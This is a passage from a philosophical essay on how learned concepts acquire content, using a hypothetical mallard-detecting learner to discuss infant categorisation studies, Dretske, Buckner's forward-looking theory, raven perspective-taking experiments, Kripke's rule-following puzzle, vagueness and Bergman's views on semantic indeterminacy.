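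Mareschal, French and Quinn (2000), in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, argued that a full explanation also needs a mechanism, and proposed a small artificial neural network. The network learns to reproduce measurements of the animals in the pictures, and its error on a new picture represents how long an infant would look. After training on a varied set of dogs, it makes smaller errors on cats than it makes on dogs after training on a uniform set of cats, although it has no concept of a dog or a cat and doesn't reason about where its examples came from.

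French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, explain the asymmetry by how the features overlap. For example, if some measurement runs from 2 to 10 in the dog pictures and from 4 to 6 in the cat pictures, every cat falls within the dogs' range, but many dogs fall outside the cats' range. When they chose new pictures that reversed or removed this relationship, the asymmetry reversed or disappeared in both infants and the model. This is stronger evidence than the fit of the original network, a network that Mermillod and colleagues (2013) argue models older infants better than three- and four-month-olds.

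The effect occurs with faces as well as pets. In *Development of category formation for faces*, Damon and colleagues (2016) found that nine-month-olds who had seen children's faces looked longer at a new infant's face, but those who had seen infants' faces didn't look longer at a new child's. Twelve-month-olds distinguished the two categories whichever they had seen first.

Looking times are a limited measure of acceptance. An infant that looks equally at a cat and a dog may find both fairly familiar without judging that the cat is a dog. Quinn and colleagues also assume that infants this young categorise animals by how they look and know little else about them. The 2001 study *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* found that outlines alone were enough for infants to form separate categories, but this doesn't establish that the categories are about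 outlines rather than animals.

### From what a learner accepts to what its concept means

That further step needs a premise about content. The simplest is that a learner's concept correctly applies to exactly the things the learner is disposed to accept after generalising from its sample. Given this premise, the experiments would show that samples shape content as well as behaviour. The infants who saw varied dogs would have a concept that includes cats, while those who saw similar dogs would have one that excludes them.

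The premise is too strong, because it brings back the list view. After seeing three Dalmatians, adults still accepted other breeds 16% of the time, and on this premise none of those choices could be a mistake. A better, weaker premise is that a concept's content is the candidate most favoured by the sample and the learner's bias together, and that any response departing from it is an error. If three Dalmatians lead someone to favour "Dalmatian", that person is wrong to accept a poodle. Unlike Dretske's appeal to the learning period, this premise doesn't require the learner to have responded perfectly during training.

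The Bayesian model doesn't establish the weaker premise, though, because it starts with a set of candidate concepts and assumes that the learner can tell what each one covers. It explains how a learner might choose between "Dalmatian" and "dog", but not how either concept got its content. Caplan's model adds to the difficulty because it produces similar choices without ranking a set of candidates. We therefore can't tell from learners' behaviour which candidate they favour, or even whether they have several.

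Xu and Tenenbaum note that they studied only which things a word applies to. The children in their study might have learned a category of dogs, or a range of similar-looking things that included the dogs in the test. The results can't show which, because the toys fit both possibilities, just as the mallards fit both "duck" and "duck-looking thing".

*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes someone who grows up seeing no dogs except small black ones, and nothing else that is small and black. "Small and black" then picks out every dog in that person's surroundings. In the wider world, it would include black rocks and exclude white poodles, whereas the natural extension of "dog" would do the opposite. Artificial neural networks often extend the wrong rule. Both rules fit the sample perfectly, so the weaker premise gives "dog" as the content only if the learner's bias favours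 animals over colours and sizes.

The premise that the sample and the learner's own bias settle what a concept includes is also less plausible for words than for infants' categories, because a word already has a meaning for the people who use it. If Mr Frog's people call every dog a "fep", a child who has seen three Dalmatians called feps and refuses to give him a poodle when he asks for a fep has made a reasonable guess but got the word wrong. There is no such standard for the category a three-month-old forms from photographs.

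The mallard learner is closer to the infant. It saw mallards because they were the ducks on the pond, not because someone chose them to teach it a word. Under weak sampling, those encounters support "mallard" and "duck" equally, so which of the two the learner's detector represents depends on its existing bias and not on how many mallards it saw.

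## What a later correction does to content

Suppose the mallard learner finds out that decoys are plastic, and decoys stop activating its detector. The correction may have changed the detector's content from "duck or decoy" to "duck", in which case the eight earlier responses to decoys were correct when they happened. Or the content may have been "duck" all along, in which case those responses were errors and the learner has only become better at finding ducks.

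### Two accounts of one correction

The correction changed the detector, and nothing in the learner's past had marked its earlier responses to decoys as mistakes. Anyone who thinks content depends on what a state currently responds to will say the content changed too. Other cases of retraining support this view. If a keeper started feeding the learner only when it found hens, the detector might stop responding to drakes, but we wouldn't conclude that every earlier response to a drake had been a mistake.

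The argument that the detector's content was "duck" all along depends on why the learner changed. The learner picked up a decoy, expecting it to be warm and feathered, and found that it was plastic. If the content had been "duck or decoy", discovering that the object was a decoy would have confirmed the response, and the learner would have had nothing to correct.

But an expectation can fail for more than one reason. If polluted water makes the mallards on the pond poisonous, a learner that eats one may fall ill and stop responding to mallards. Its expectation of a good meal was wrong, but the thing it ate was a mallard. A single failure therefore can't show whether the detector picked out the wrong thing or the learner was wrong about what such things are like. The keeper's drakes are similar, since a drake that no longer brings food also disappoints the learner. To defend the claim that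 the content was "duck" all along, we need to explain which disappointments are evidence of misrepresentation.

### Learning new signs of the same thing

In his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", which Slater examines in detail, Dretske connected error with the capacity to keep learning. He accepted that we can always describe the magnets of the ocean bacteria as representing only the local magnetic field, and concluded that creatures this simple have no clear capacity to misrepresent.

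A creature with several senses is harder to describe in this way. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, notes that Dretske considered using several input channels to fix content before he added learning, and that the philosopher Dan Lloyd later tried to do without learning. Lloyd imagined a device called Squint, which moves forward only when both of its light sensors fire. The sensors' fields of view cross at one spot. Suppose the chance of a light at any given place, including that spot, is 0.1. A single light at the spot would set off both sensors. Two separate lights, one in each field, could do the same, but the probability of any particular pair is only 0.01. On Lloyd's theory, Squint represents the single light because it is the most likely single event that could set off both sensors.

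A sceptic can still say that Squint represents the firing of its two sensors, or that an animal with eyes and ears represents "this look or that sound". Dretske's argument from learning, which the mallard detector can illustrate, is meant to exclude such lists.

1. At first, only the outline of a duck activates the detector.
2. The learner often hears quacking when it sees the outline, and eventually quacking alone activates the detector. Later, the whistle of wings does too.
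3. At any stage we could list the signs that activate the detector. But the list keeps growing, so there is no one sign, and no one list of signs, that the detector has indicated throughout.
4. If the detector has the function of indicating something, that thing must stay the same over time. So it can't be any of the signs.
5. The detector has indicated ducks throughout, because the learner picked up each new sign only through its connection with ducks. Ducks can therefore be what it has the function of indicating. If a hunter's duck call activates it when there is no duck, it misrepresents.

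Slater objects that the third step could mean either that the list can change or that it actually does. If it only has to be able to change, the step holds for a sheltered animal that could learn new signs but has only ever met one. Yet it is hard to see why that animal's state can't have the function of indicating that one sign. After all, Dretske let the meaning of a doorbell depend on who actually rings doorbells in the neighbourhood. If the list must actually change, the argument applies only to animals that have learned new signs. Slater also asks why a state that changes slowly couldn't have a different meaning in each period.

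Dretske thought that almost any stimulus could become a sign of almost anything. On that view, a list of every sign the learner could ever acquire wouldn't change, but it also wouldn't distinguish ducks from unrelated things such as doorbells.

The argument's main limitation is that it addresses only the distality problem. It gives a reason to think the detector represents something on the pond rather than a sound or a retinal image. It doesn't exclude decoys, because the detector has also indicated "duck or decoy" throughout. Excluding decoys requires a learner that can give up responses as well as acquire them.

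### Frogs and people

In a 1990 passage quoted in Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022), Fodor argued that people, unlike frogs, can discover their mistakes. Fodor sometimes swats at something that only looks like a fly, and Macbeth is startled by a dagger that isn't there, but both can find out that they were wrong. According to Fodor, a frog has no way to tell flies from pellets, so it can never recover from its mistake and is "prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever".

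Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, explain that recovering from a mistake requires expectations that can fail. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake expects it to be scaly and able to bite. Someone who takes white grains for salt can discover the mistake when something expected is missing, such as a salty taste, or when something unexpected appears, such as mould. In contrast, a network might classify faces as old simply by detecting wrinkles. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya deny that it has made a mistake by its own standards, because the painted wrinkles are there and the network predicts nothing else that could turn out to be false.

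This suggests that how we should describe the mallard learner's correction depends on what the learner expected beforehand. If the detector's activation already led it to expect feathers and quacking, the decoys violated those expectations, and we have some reason to call its earlier responses errors. If the detector responded only to a shape and led to no further expectations, the later training gave it a new content. A learner with only a few weak expectations would fall between the two.

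### The direction of future corrections

Buckner develops this idea into a forward-looking theory of content, on which a representation's content is the property in its environment that it would very likely come to indicate better if a properly working learning system changed it through error correction. A representation can therefore have the content "duck" while it still responds to decoys, as long as further learning would tend to make it a better indicator of ducks.

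The theory applies only to states that an animal can revise when its predictions fail. Buckner allows that natural selection and simple conditioning may produce more basic kinds of content. A frog's state could have one of these basic kinds, but if frogs are as inflexible as Fodor supposed, it doesn't have the kind that correction makes possible.

Buckner illustrates the theory with Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in learning and memory. The model is an artificial neural network that receives a stream of sensory information, compresses it through a middle layer with fewer units than the input has, and uses the resulting pattern of activity to predict what will come next. It then adjusts the connections between its units based on the difference between its prediction and the input that actually arrives, so it needs no teacher to label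 anything as a duck.

To see how such learning could affect the mallard detector, suppose it scores each object on three features and activates if the score is at least 0.5. This invented detector is much simpler than the Gluck and Myers network. Before correction, having a duck's shape adds 0.6 to the score, while moving like a duck and quacking add 0.2 each. A decoy has the right shape, so the detector activates, and the learner wrongly predicts that the decoy will move like a duck and quack. After many such errors, shape adds 0.4 and the other two features add 0.3 each.

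| Object | Features present | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mallard | shape, movement, quacking | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| plastic decoy | shape | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| duck covered in oil | movement, quacking | 0.4 | 0.6 |

After correction, the detector stops responding to decoys and starts responding to ducks so oily that they no longer look like ducks, even if the learner has never encountered an oily duck. This second change makes sense if the corrections were improving the learner's ability to find ducks, but it would be a coincidence if they had only removed decoys from a list.

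The network is under pressure to separate things that lead to different outcomes. Buckner's example comes from the psychologist William James, who learned to tell claret from Burgundy by trying to predict their labels. The wines tasted almost the same to James at first, but with practice the small differences came to seem large. The network is also under pressure to treat things alike when they lead to the same outcomes, because its middle layer can't store every pattern separately. Two things can also come to be treated alike suddenly, as when Oedipus discovers that his wife Jocasta is his mother and can apply everything he believes about his wife or his mother to the same person.

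Together, these pressures tend to move a representation towards a stable group of features that occur together. Buckner compares such a group to a basin in a landscape. Near the bottom of a basin, moving further down reduces prediction errors, while moving up increases them and so leads to more changes. For simple animals, these groups usually correspond to natural kinds, because members of a kind reliably share many features.

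The theory is meant to explain an ordinary mistake. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she said "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell tigers from cats, so we can't call this an error by comparing it with an earlier period when she responded perfectly. If her concept covered cats, tigers and anything else she would have confused with them, she was right. Buckner finds it more natural to say that the tiger looked like a cat to her. On this theory, her concept already meant "cat" because she had learned enough about cats for future corrections to lead her reliably towards picking them out.

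### Circularity, backward causation and bad corrections

The definition may seem circular because content depends on how the system would correct its errors, yet identifying those errors seems to require knowing the content. Buckner replies that the system needs only to compare its predictions with what it senses. When a decoy fails to quack, the system doesn't have to know that its representation means "duck" or where future learning will lead. The reply depends on simpler states, such as those that respond to quacking, already having some content, so disputes about whether a simple state represents a sound or the thing that made it would remain.

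The theory doesn't require the future to affect the present. Today's error signal results from the decoy's failure to quack, not from the detector's later improvement. The learner already has a tendency to change in a certain way, much as a glass is fragile before it breaks.

A third worry is that the theory makes every correction right by definition. But a learner that has picked up one decoy might overreact and stop treating anything that floats as a duck, and Buckner can call this a bad correction. The learner will be surprised when some of those floating things quack, and these surprises will lead to further changes, so only corrections that reduce errors tend to last.

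Appealing to later correction works less well if the learner avoids the evidence that would correct it. An animal that falls ill after eating a harmless food may never eat it again, so it never discovers that the food was safe and its mistaken correction persists. Buckner could say that a properly working system would explore more, but then we need to know how much exploration is proper. Never testing a suspicious food again may be sensible if a mistake would be harmful enough.

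### Ravens and the peephole

Buckner argues that the theory can help settle disputes about what animals represent. In an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues in 2000, subordinate chimpanzees were more likely to take food that a dominant rival couldn't see. Some researchers concluded that chimpanzees represent what others see. Others replied that the chimpanzees represent only line of gaze, an imaginary line running from an animal's head or eyes to the nearest opaque object.

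Researchers have a similar disagreement about scrub jays, which hide food again if another bird was watching the first time. Nicola Clayton and colleagues think the jays take the other bird's perspective, while Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli think the jays have learned to hide food again after being watched. *After 150 years of watching* points out that both explanations rely on the same kind of experience.

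*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) tested whether ravens could recognise that others might see them when there was no gaze to follow. Ten ravens hid food in a room next to another raven's room. Each had four trials with the window between the rooms open and four with it closed. The researchers measured how quickly the birds finished hiding food and how often they returned to improve the hiding place.

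The ravens then learned to look through peepholes themselves. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* explains that they watched through one peephole as an experimenter hid food, but could see nothing through a second, blocked one. They also learned to steal the food they had seen the experimenter hide. Finally, they hid food with the window closed and a peephole open. A loudspeaker next door played recorded raven sounds, but no other raven was there.

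| Condition | Next room | How the raven hid its food |
|---|---|---|
| window open | a visible raven | quickly, with fewer return visits |
| window closed | a raven it could hear but not see | more slowly, with more return visits |
| window closed, peephole open | raven sounds from a loudspeaker | much as with the window open |

The ravens had never hidden food near an open peephole before, so they couldn't have learned from experience that this led to theft. Buckner suggests they had discovered that a bird can use either a peephole or an open window to find food to steal, so they began to treat the two situations as the same and applied what they already knew about windows to peepholes. A representation of "seeing" would allow this, but a representation of visible gaze would not, because there was no gaze to detect.

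The experiment is good evidence that the ravens used more than gaze by the end. Buckner also concludes that they represented seeing even before they learned about peepholes. This is harder to establish, because the peephole training might have changed a representation of gaze into a representation of seeing. The ravens also learned a new sign rather than giving up a mistaken response, so the result is more like Dretske's example of learning new signs than the mallard learner's rejection of decoys. Buckner acknowledges that some sceptics remain unconvinced, but cites a similar result in which chimpanzees used the colour of a box as the new sign.

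### Corrections that could go either way

The child at the zoo might have been equally close to learning about cats and about tigers. Buckner accepts that the child's representation could then split into two, one for cats and one for tigers. An unlikely series of corrections might also move the representation from one content to another.

Splitting makes it hard to say what the original representation meant. If it meant "cat or tiger", she was right to call the tiger a kitty, which is the conclusion the theory was supposed to avoid. If it meant "cat", we need a reason to prefer the cat half of the split. If it had no definite content of the ambitious kind before it split, the theory doesn't explain her mistake. Buckner regards these as questions for further research, and they seem manageable as long as most representations have one clear direction in which to develop.

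A more serious problem arises when identical learners live in different places. Twins of the mallard learner might have the same detector, expectations and past experiences but arrive at different ponds. At one pond, all ducks are good to eat. At the other, mallards are good to eat but every other duck tastes foul. On the first day, before either twin has eaten anything, each twin's detector activates for a teal.

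If the twins mainly try to predict meals, further learning will lead the first twin towards "duck" and the second towards "mallard". On Buckner's theory, the first twin's response is correct and the second twin's is wrong, although their bodies and pasts are identical. Many philosophers already accept that surroundings affect content, since people in 1700 could refer to H2O without knowing any chemistry. But those people had drunk H2O all their lives, whereas the twins have only just arrived in their surroundings.

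A theory that fixes content by past events would give the twins the same content. Buckner contrasts the forward-looking theory with Dan Ryder's, which also emphasises prediction but fixes content by the past sources of a neuron's successful adjustments. This avoids the problem of the twins, but Buckner worries that it allows only modest contents, because past indication may be enough to explain past success.

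To apply the forward-looking theory, we also have to decide how large the environment is. If it is a single pond, a duck hunter could change the content of a concept several times a year just by migrating. If it includes every pond the hunter might visit, corrections could conflict and leave no single likely result. The theory works best for learners that stay in fairly uniform surroundings.

### Errors that no evidence would correct

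Some errors might never lead to a failed prediction. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) asks us to suppose that nothing really has the colours we see. Our experience of a tomato as red would then be false in the same way every time we looked at one. Mendelovici compares such experiences to a test that gives consistent results but doesn't measure what it is supposed to.

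Consistent errors can be useful. You could still find your car by looking for the red one, even if it wasn't really red, because it would look the same each time. Similarly, even if sweetness and bitterness weren't properties of food, experiencing sugary foods as sweet and many poisons as bitter would still help you to eat the right things.

Mendelovici argues that theories based on causes or indication have trouble accounting for errors like these. Such theories usually base a representation's content on cases where it works well, for example by helping an animal survive. But colour experiences would work well even if they were always false. A theory based on evolutionary function could allow the error if our ancestors had lived among coloured things and the colours had since disappeared. Even then, the error would be temporary, because our descendants' experiences would come to represent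 whatever had been useful to us, such as the way surfaces reflect light.

Mendelovici's objection also applies to Buckner's theory, which came later. If colour experience is useful and never leads to a failed prediction, it won't be revised towards a different content, so the theory can't count it as consistently false. Buckner accepts this kind of result, and thinks that if an agent couldn't improve even when given strong evidence of error, we shouldn't credit it with a content that goes beyond what it could learn to distinguish, because we couldn't use any experiment on its behaviour to find out which such content it had.

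That is a reasonable rule for choosing experiments, but it is less convincing as a claim about what makes a representation false, because an experience can apparently be useful without being true. But the colour example is also controversial, because someone who thinks that "red" just means a way of reflecting light will deny that our experiences are false.

A less controversial example is a pond with robot ducks that look, move and quack like real ones, and always escape before anyone can catch them. The mallard learner's predictions never fail, so in this environment correction won't lead it to exclude the robots. But it would stop responding to them if someone opened one and showed it the motor. Fodor's comparison with the frog suggests that the earlier responses are errors because the learner could correct them in this way. Buckner's definition depends on what is likely in the environment,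 so it seems to count those responses as correct.

We could change the definition to include corrections that would follow from any evidence. Responses to the robots would then count as errors, but the definition would also include evidence that trains the learner to do something new. For example, with enough rewards for finding hens, the learner would come to ignore drakes. We would still have the original problem of distinguishing evidence about what the detector already represents from training that gives it another content.

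### When a teacher makes the correction

A teacher can correct a learner whose predictions never fail. Suppose two people each teach the learner to sort birds. One accepts only mallards, and the other any duck. Both reject decoys, but when the learner picks out a teal, the first teacher says no and the second says yes. The teal is the same in both cases, but the corrections differ because the teachers already have different concepts and are trying to pass them on.

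Buckner excludes teachers' signals from the basic theory because they leave the content of the teacher's own concept unexplained. The reply that a teacher would have corrected Dretske's learner has the same problem.

The line between the two kinds of correction isn't always clear. James was predicting the labels on wine bottles, which somebody had chosen. A child at a zoo may learn about tigers because a parent says "That's a tiger". To the child, the parent's words are one more thing to predict. Buckner's theory can therefore include a spoken correction as part of the environment, but the direction of the child's learning then depends partly on what the parent means by "tiger".

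People can also defer to a teacher, which means treating the teacher's concept as the standard for their own. Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but argued that the word "elm" still referred to elms when he used it because other people could tell the difference. Similarly, a child who uses "duck" to mean whatever adults mean by it is wrong to call a decoy a duck, even before anyone corrects the mistake.

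A learner that responds only to a teacher's rewards doesn't defer in this sense. Suppose the teacher mistakes a distant decoy for a duck and rewards the learner for picking it out. The response was correct if the teacher's verdicts set the standard, but both were wrong if the learner is trying to share the teacher's concept. A person can ask the teacher to look again and accept that an earlier "yes" was a mistake, which gives us reason to think the person is aiming at the teacher's concept. We have no comparable reason to think this of a pigeon that pecks for food.

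Deference also explains corrections that the learner's own predictions would probably never produce. A child who calls a whale a fish may expect only that it will swim and live in the sea, and both expectations are correct. A teacher can still correct the child, because biologists classify animals by more than where they live. Buckner suggests that such communication could support a further level of content, in which people share concepts and use theories to improve them.

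### Finitely many corrections

A learner receives only a finite number of corrections, whether from teachers or from failed predictions. Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) uses this fact in a sceptical argument inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his example, someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that the right answer is 5, because the person had always used "plus" to mean "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. Every earlier sum, and every correction a teacher ever made, fits both rules.

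We can make up a similar rival to "duck". Let a "quuck" be anything that is either a duck or a decoy made from a material nobody has invented yet. Corrections involving plastic and wooden decoys fit "quuck" as well as they fit "duck". If someone invents the new material and the learner rejects a decoy made from it, that rules out "quuck". But no finite number of corrections will exclude every such rival, because we can always invent another that differs from "duck" only for decoys made from the next new material.

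Kripke raised three problems for appeals to dispositions, such as the reply that the learner is disposed to reject decoys made from any material, even materials it will never encounter. First, people's dispositions are limited, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes, and someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit still means addition. Third, a meaning is supposed to determine what a person should do, not just what they are disposed to do.

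Buckner's theory answers the problem of mistakes well because it can distinguish a learner's current responses from the ones the learner would settle on after correction. It can also exclude "quuck", since ducks and decoys made of some unknown material don't form a stable group whose features occur together. But corrections alone don't exclude "quuck", so the theory also relies on how things cluster in the world and on the network's limited capacity, much as Lewis relied on some properties being more natural than others.

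The third, harder problem is to explain why a learner's present responses should count as wrong just because later ones would be different. Buckner can say that the learner treats a failed prediction as an error, because it responds by changing, but this may explain only why its responses tend to move in a certain direction. An animal that permanently avoids a harmless food has also settled on a stable response, and we don't want to say that its earlier willingness to eat the food was the mistake.

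Even if we consider only natural groups, corrections about decoys can't settle whether the mallard detector means "mallard" or "duck", because decoys are neither mallards nor ducks. Teal could help, depending on what the learner expects. If it expects feathers and an edible bird, a teal will meet its expectations, and further learning should favour "duck". If it expects a mallard's call but hears a teal drake's whistle, the failed prediction will favour "mallard". If it expects both an edible bird and a mallard's call, a teal might meet only the first expectation.

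## Vagueness and indeterminacy in concept content

If a teal meets some of a learner's expectations but not others, there may be no definite answer to whether the learner's detector represents mallards or ducks. This indeterminacy is different from vagueness. A vague concept has borderline cases and no evident sharp cut-off, and a learner could have a vague concept even if we knew exactly which concept it was.

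### A hybrid, a teal and a decoy

Suppose the mallard detector activates for a teal, a plastic decoy, and the offspring of a mallard and a pintail (another species of duck).

Even if we knew the hybrid's whole family tree and knew that the detector's content is "mallard", we might still be unable to say whether the response was correct, and more research into the bird wouldn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness calls this "inquiry resistance". One of its examples is the question of how tall the tallest short man is.

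A teal is clearly a duck and not a mallard. The detector's response to a teal was correct if the detector's content is "duck" and wrong if it is "mallard", so any doubt about whether it was correct is about the learner, not the bird. If all the facts about the learner and its surroundings leave both contents open, the detector's content is indeterminate.

Anyone who has handled the decoy can tell that it isn't a duck, so for them it isn't a doubtful case. If the detector's content is "duck or decoy", its response to the decoy was correct, and we might know exactly which kinds of thing that content covers.

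In the pond example, the number of errors depends much more on the choice of content than on how the hybrids are classified. Suppose four of the 40 other ducks are mallard hybrids, and three of these activate the detector. Counting every hybrid as a mallard would reduce the errors under "mallard" only from 20 to 17, whereas changing the content to "duck" would reduce them to 8.

Vagueness also differs from generality. "Duck" covers more kinds of bird than "mallard", but that doesn't make it vaguer, and the hybrid is a borderline mallard but clearly a duck. Vagueness is closer to ambiguity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's 2026 entry on vagueness treats a vague word as having many precise readings that lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall". The readings of an ambiguous word, such as "bat", are usually unrelated. "Mallard" and "duck"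 fit neither pattern, since every mallard is a duck but no series of tiny steps connects the two meanings.

### Vague lists and precise properties

A concept's content can be vague or precise, whether it is a property or a list.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| List | "two or four or six" | "duck or decoy" |
| Single property | "heavier than one kilogram" | "heavy" |

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "two or four or six" to distinguish vagueness from uncertainty. If someone tells you a family has two or four or six children, you don't know how many there are, but you know exactly which numbers would make the statement true. "Duck or decoy" is different because its parts are vague. When someone carves a decoy from a block of wood, no single stroke turns the block into a decoy.

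So we can't conclude from borderline cases that a learned concept's content is a single property, or from a sharp boundary that it is a list.

### Precise versions and hidden boundaries

Whether the response to the hybrid was an error depends on the theory of vagueness. According to supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, a vague word has many admissible precise versions. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

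Suppose each precise version of "mallard" requires some minimum percentage of mallard ancestry, and any minimum from 40% to 90% is admissible. A bird with 25% mallard ancestry is then not a mallard, and one with 95% is. The hybrid has 50%, so it is a mallard on some versions but not on others, and the response to it was neither correct nor an error.

An "either/or" category can definitely apply to something even when neither of its parts definitely does. If every admissible version of the concepts "mallard" and "pintail" divides the two kinds of duck without leaving a gap, then every version classifies a hybrid as one or the other. The hybrid is therefore definitely a "mallard or pintail", although it is not definitely either.

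Timothy Williamson's epistemic view is that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. Perhaps a mallard needs at least 71.3% mallard ancestry. If so, the response to the hybrid was wrong, although we could never find that out. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that such boundaries exist. The view is especially demanding for a learned detector, because something about the learner or its surroundings would have to set the boundary at 71.3% rather than 71.4%, and no account of training or correction provides anything so exact. A defender could reply that the facts do determine a number, in a way too complicated for us to trace.

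Neither theory tells us whether the detector represents mallards or ducks, and both agree that the decoy is not a mallard.

Supervaluationism also has a problem. The limits of 40% and 90% are sharp, yet it seems no easier to believe that a bird at 39.9% is definitely not a mallard while one at 40% is a borderline case. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that borderline cases have borderline cases too. Mark Sainsbury's lecture *Concepts Without Boundaries* (1990) illustrates this with childhood. It would be absurd for a single heartbeat to end someone's childhood, or even the period when they are definitely a child. Adding more divisions doesn't help, because the set of cases free from any doubt will always have a sharp edge. Fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, has the same difficulty at the point where the degree reaches 1.

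Sainsbury concludes that vague concepts have no boundaries, not even blurred ones. On this view there is strictly no set of mallards, because a set either contains a thing or doesn't, so talk of a vague concept's extension is a simplification. We can still say that the concept "mallard" applies to a thing if it is a mallard. This statement is as vague as the concept, but Sainsbury thinks a precise one would be inaccurate.

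*Concepts Without Boundaries* also proposes that people learn such concepts by starting with clear examples and contrasting them with clear examples of rival concepts, as with red and yellow. Mountains and television sets are definitely not children, but only the contrast with adults helps someone learn what "child" excludes. During its training, the mallard learner could tell mallards from twigs, but it had no other ducks to contrast them with. If it had also learned a separate concept of pintails, we would have good reason to say that its first concept was "mallard" and not "duck", though the hybrid would still have been a borderline case.

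### Several contents for one state

Most philosophers think a theory is faulty if it leaves a state's content indeterminate. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that such a theory may be accurate, because some states, such as the one that makes a frog snap, may have several contents.

Bergman's first reason for thinking this could be so is vagueness. Bergman assumes, against Williamson, that vague words have indeterminate meanings, and points out that we communicate perfectly well with them. Their indeterminacy is limited, since no precise version of "bald" applies to a man with a full head of hair. Kripke's "quus" puzzle would be much more damaging because it seems to allow any future use of a word. Bergman thinks the frog's state is more like "bald". Its possible contents range from the visible features that trigger the snap to the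 food that makes snapping worthwhile, but don't include helicopters. If a language had a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there", a talking frog could still use it to catch flies.

Bergman's positive argument develops one by David Papineau. Even before they apply their theories, philosophers have different intuitions about which content a good theory should give the frog's representation. Some want the content to make sense of what the frog does, while others want it to reflect what the frog can tell apart. Bergman thinks the best explanation for this disagreement is that each side has identified something real, and that they disagree only about which to call "the content".

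Disagreement alone is weak evidence of indeterminacy, since people also disagree about questions that have answers. The argument is stronger here because the two sides largely agree about how frogs see, what they eat and how they evolved.

Having several contents differs from having one disjunctive content. If the mallard detector has the two contents "mallard" and "duck", its response to a teal is wrong by the first and right by the second. If it has the single content "mallard or duck", which is equivalent to "duck", the response is simply right.

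### Bergman's two tests

Accepting indeterminacy could become an excuse for any theory that fails to give a clear answer. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman, 2024) guards against this by judging indeterminate theories with the same two tests as other theories.

A theory of content specifies, for each possible content, a condition that a state must meet to have it. Bergman calls such a theory indeterminate if some state meets the conditions for two or more contents. For example, a crude theory might hold that a thought's content is any fact that helped to cause it. The mother's height and the fact that Bergman is visiting her for Christmas both helped to cause Bergman's thought "my mother is tall", so the theory gives the thought both contents. But it doesn't give the thought every content, since the first moon landing presumably had no part in causing it.

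To pass the test of theoretical adequacy, content must still fill its usual roles, which are to provide a standard of error, make sense of behaviour, and be something the state carries information about. Bergman argues that several contents can share these roles. If the mallard detector's contents were "duck-looking thing", "duck" and "mallard", a response to a mallard would be correct by all three standards, a response to a teal by the first two, and a response to a decoy by only the first. The detector would indicate "duck-looking thing" most reliably, while "duck" would better explain why a hungry learner approached.

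An obvious objection is that a representation is correct when it is true, and truth is normally all or nothing. Bergman replies that correctness and truth may differ, especially for states as simple as a frog's. But Bergman admits that the truth of sentences still needs explaining, because it is less clear what we mean by calling a sentence true if it can have several contents.

The test of extensional adequacy is whether a theory fits the contents that people attribute to states before they have a theory. People attribute different contents to the frog's state, and this variation is easier to explain if the state has more than one content. Bergman compares these people to blind men feeling different parts of an elephant. Biologists usually attribute just one content, but Bergman, borrowing an idea from Frances Egan, suggests that this may be a convenient shorthand that depends on what they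 are trying to explain.

The test is harder to pass in other cases. The general theory that Bergman examines also allows the frog's state to represent an image on the retina, an interpretation that hardly anyone accepts. Bergman leaves open whether to tolerate this or restrict the theory. People also mostly agree about what human beliefs represent, so a theory that gave every belief several contents would fail the test.

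Bergman argues in the earlier paper that this result doesn't apply to most beliefs because they have no single trigger or use. A person can discover that there is a fly in the room by seeing or hearing it, and can respond by swatting it, opening a window or ignoring it. The only condition that all these responses normally need to succeed is that there is a fly in the room. Bergman thinks that a frog would also represent flies if it could learn to ignore small, dark things that followed the pop of an air gun. But the learning might instead have changed the content, as with the mallard learner's correction.

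If Bergman is right, the mallard detector is most likely to have several contents when the learner has few ways of recognising ducks and responds to them in only one way.

Accepting several contents doesn't exclude disjunctive ones. In the 2024 paper, a content qualifies if it follows from the full set of conditions that explain past success. "There is a fly" logically implies "there is a fly or a pellet", so on a literal reading "fly or pellet" qualifies too. Bergman considers a stranger content, "insect before a certain date or pellet after it", and suggests excluding it by counting only natural resemblances to past successes. That restriction might also exclude "fly or pellet", but it assumes, as Lewis and Rupert did, that some properties are more natural than others.

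### Millikan's peaks

Ruth Millikan's explanation of vagueness starts with how things cluster in the world. In a space with a dimension for every property, each object is a point. Mallards cluster together in this space because their shared ancestry makes them alike in many ways. Pintails form another cluster, and there are few birds in between. Millikan calls these clusters peaks.

A word such as "mallard" stays in use because it helps people share information about the things around a peak. Millikan (2010), in *On Knowing the Meaning; With a Coda on Swampman*, denies that the meanings of such words depend on a common method of applying them that each generation teaches the next. Millikan (2025), in *Unicepts*, says that the names of kinds work like the names of people, which refer directly, not through a definition.

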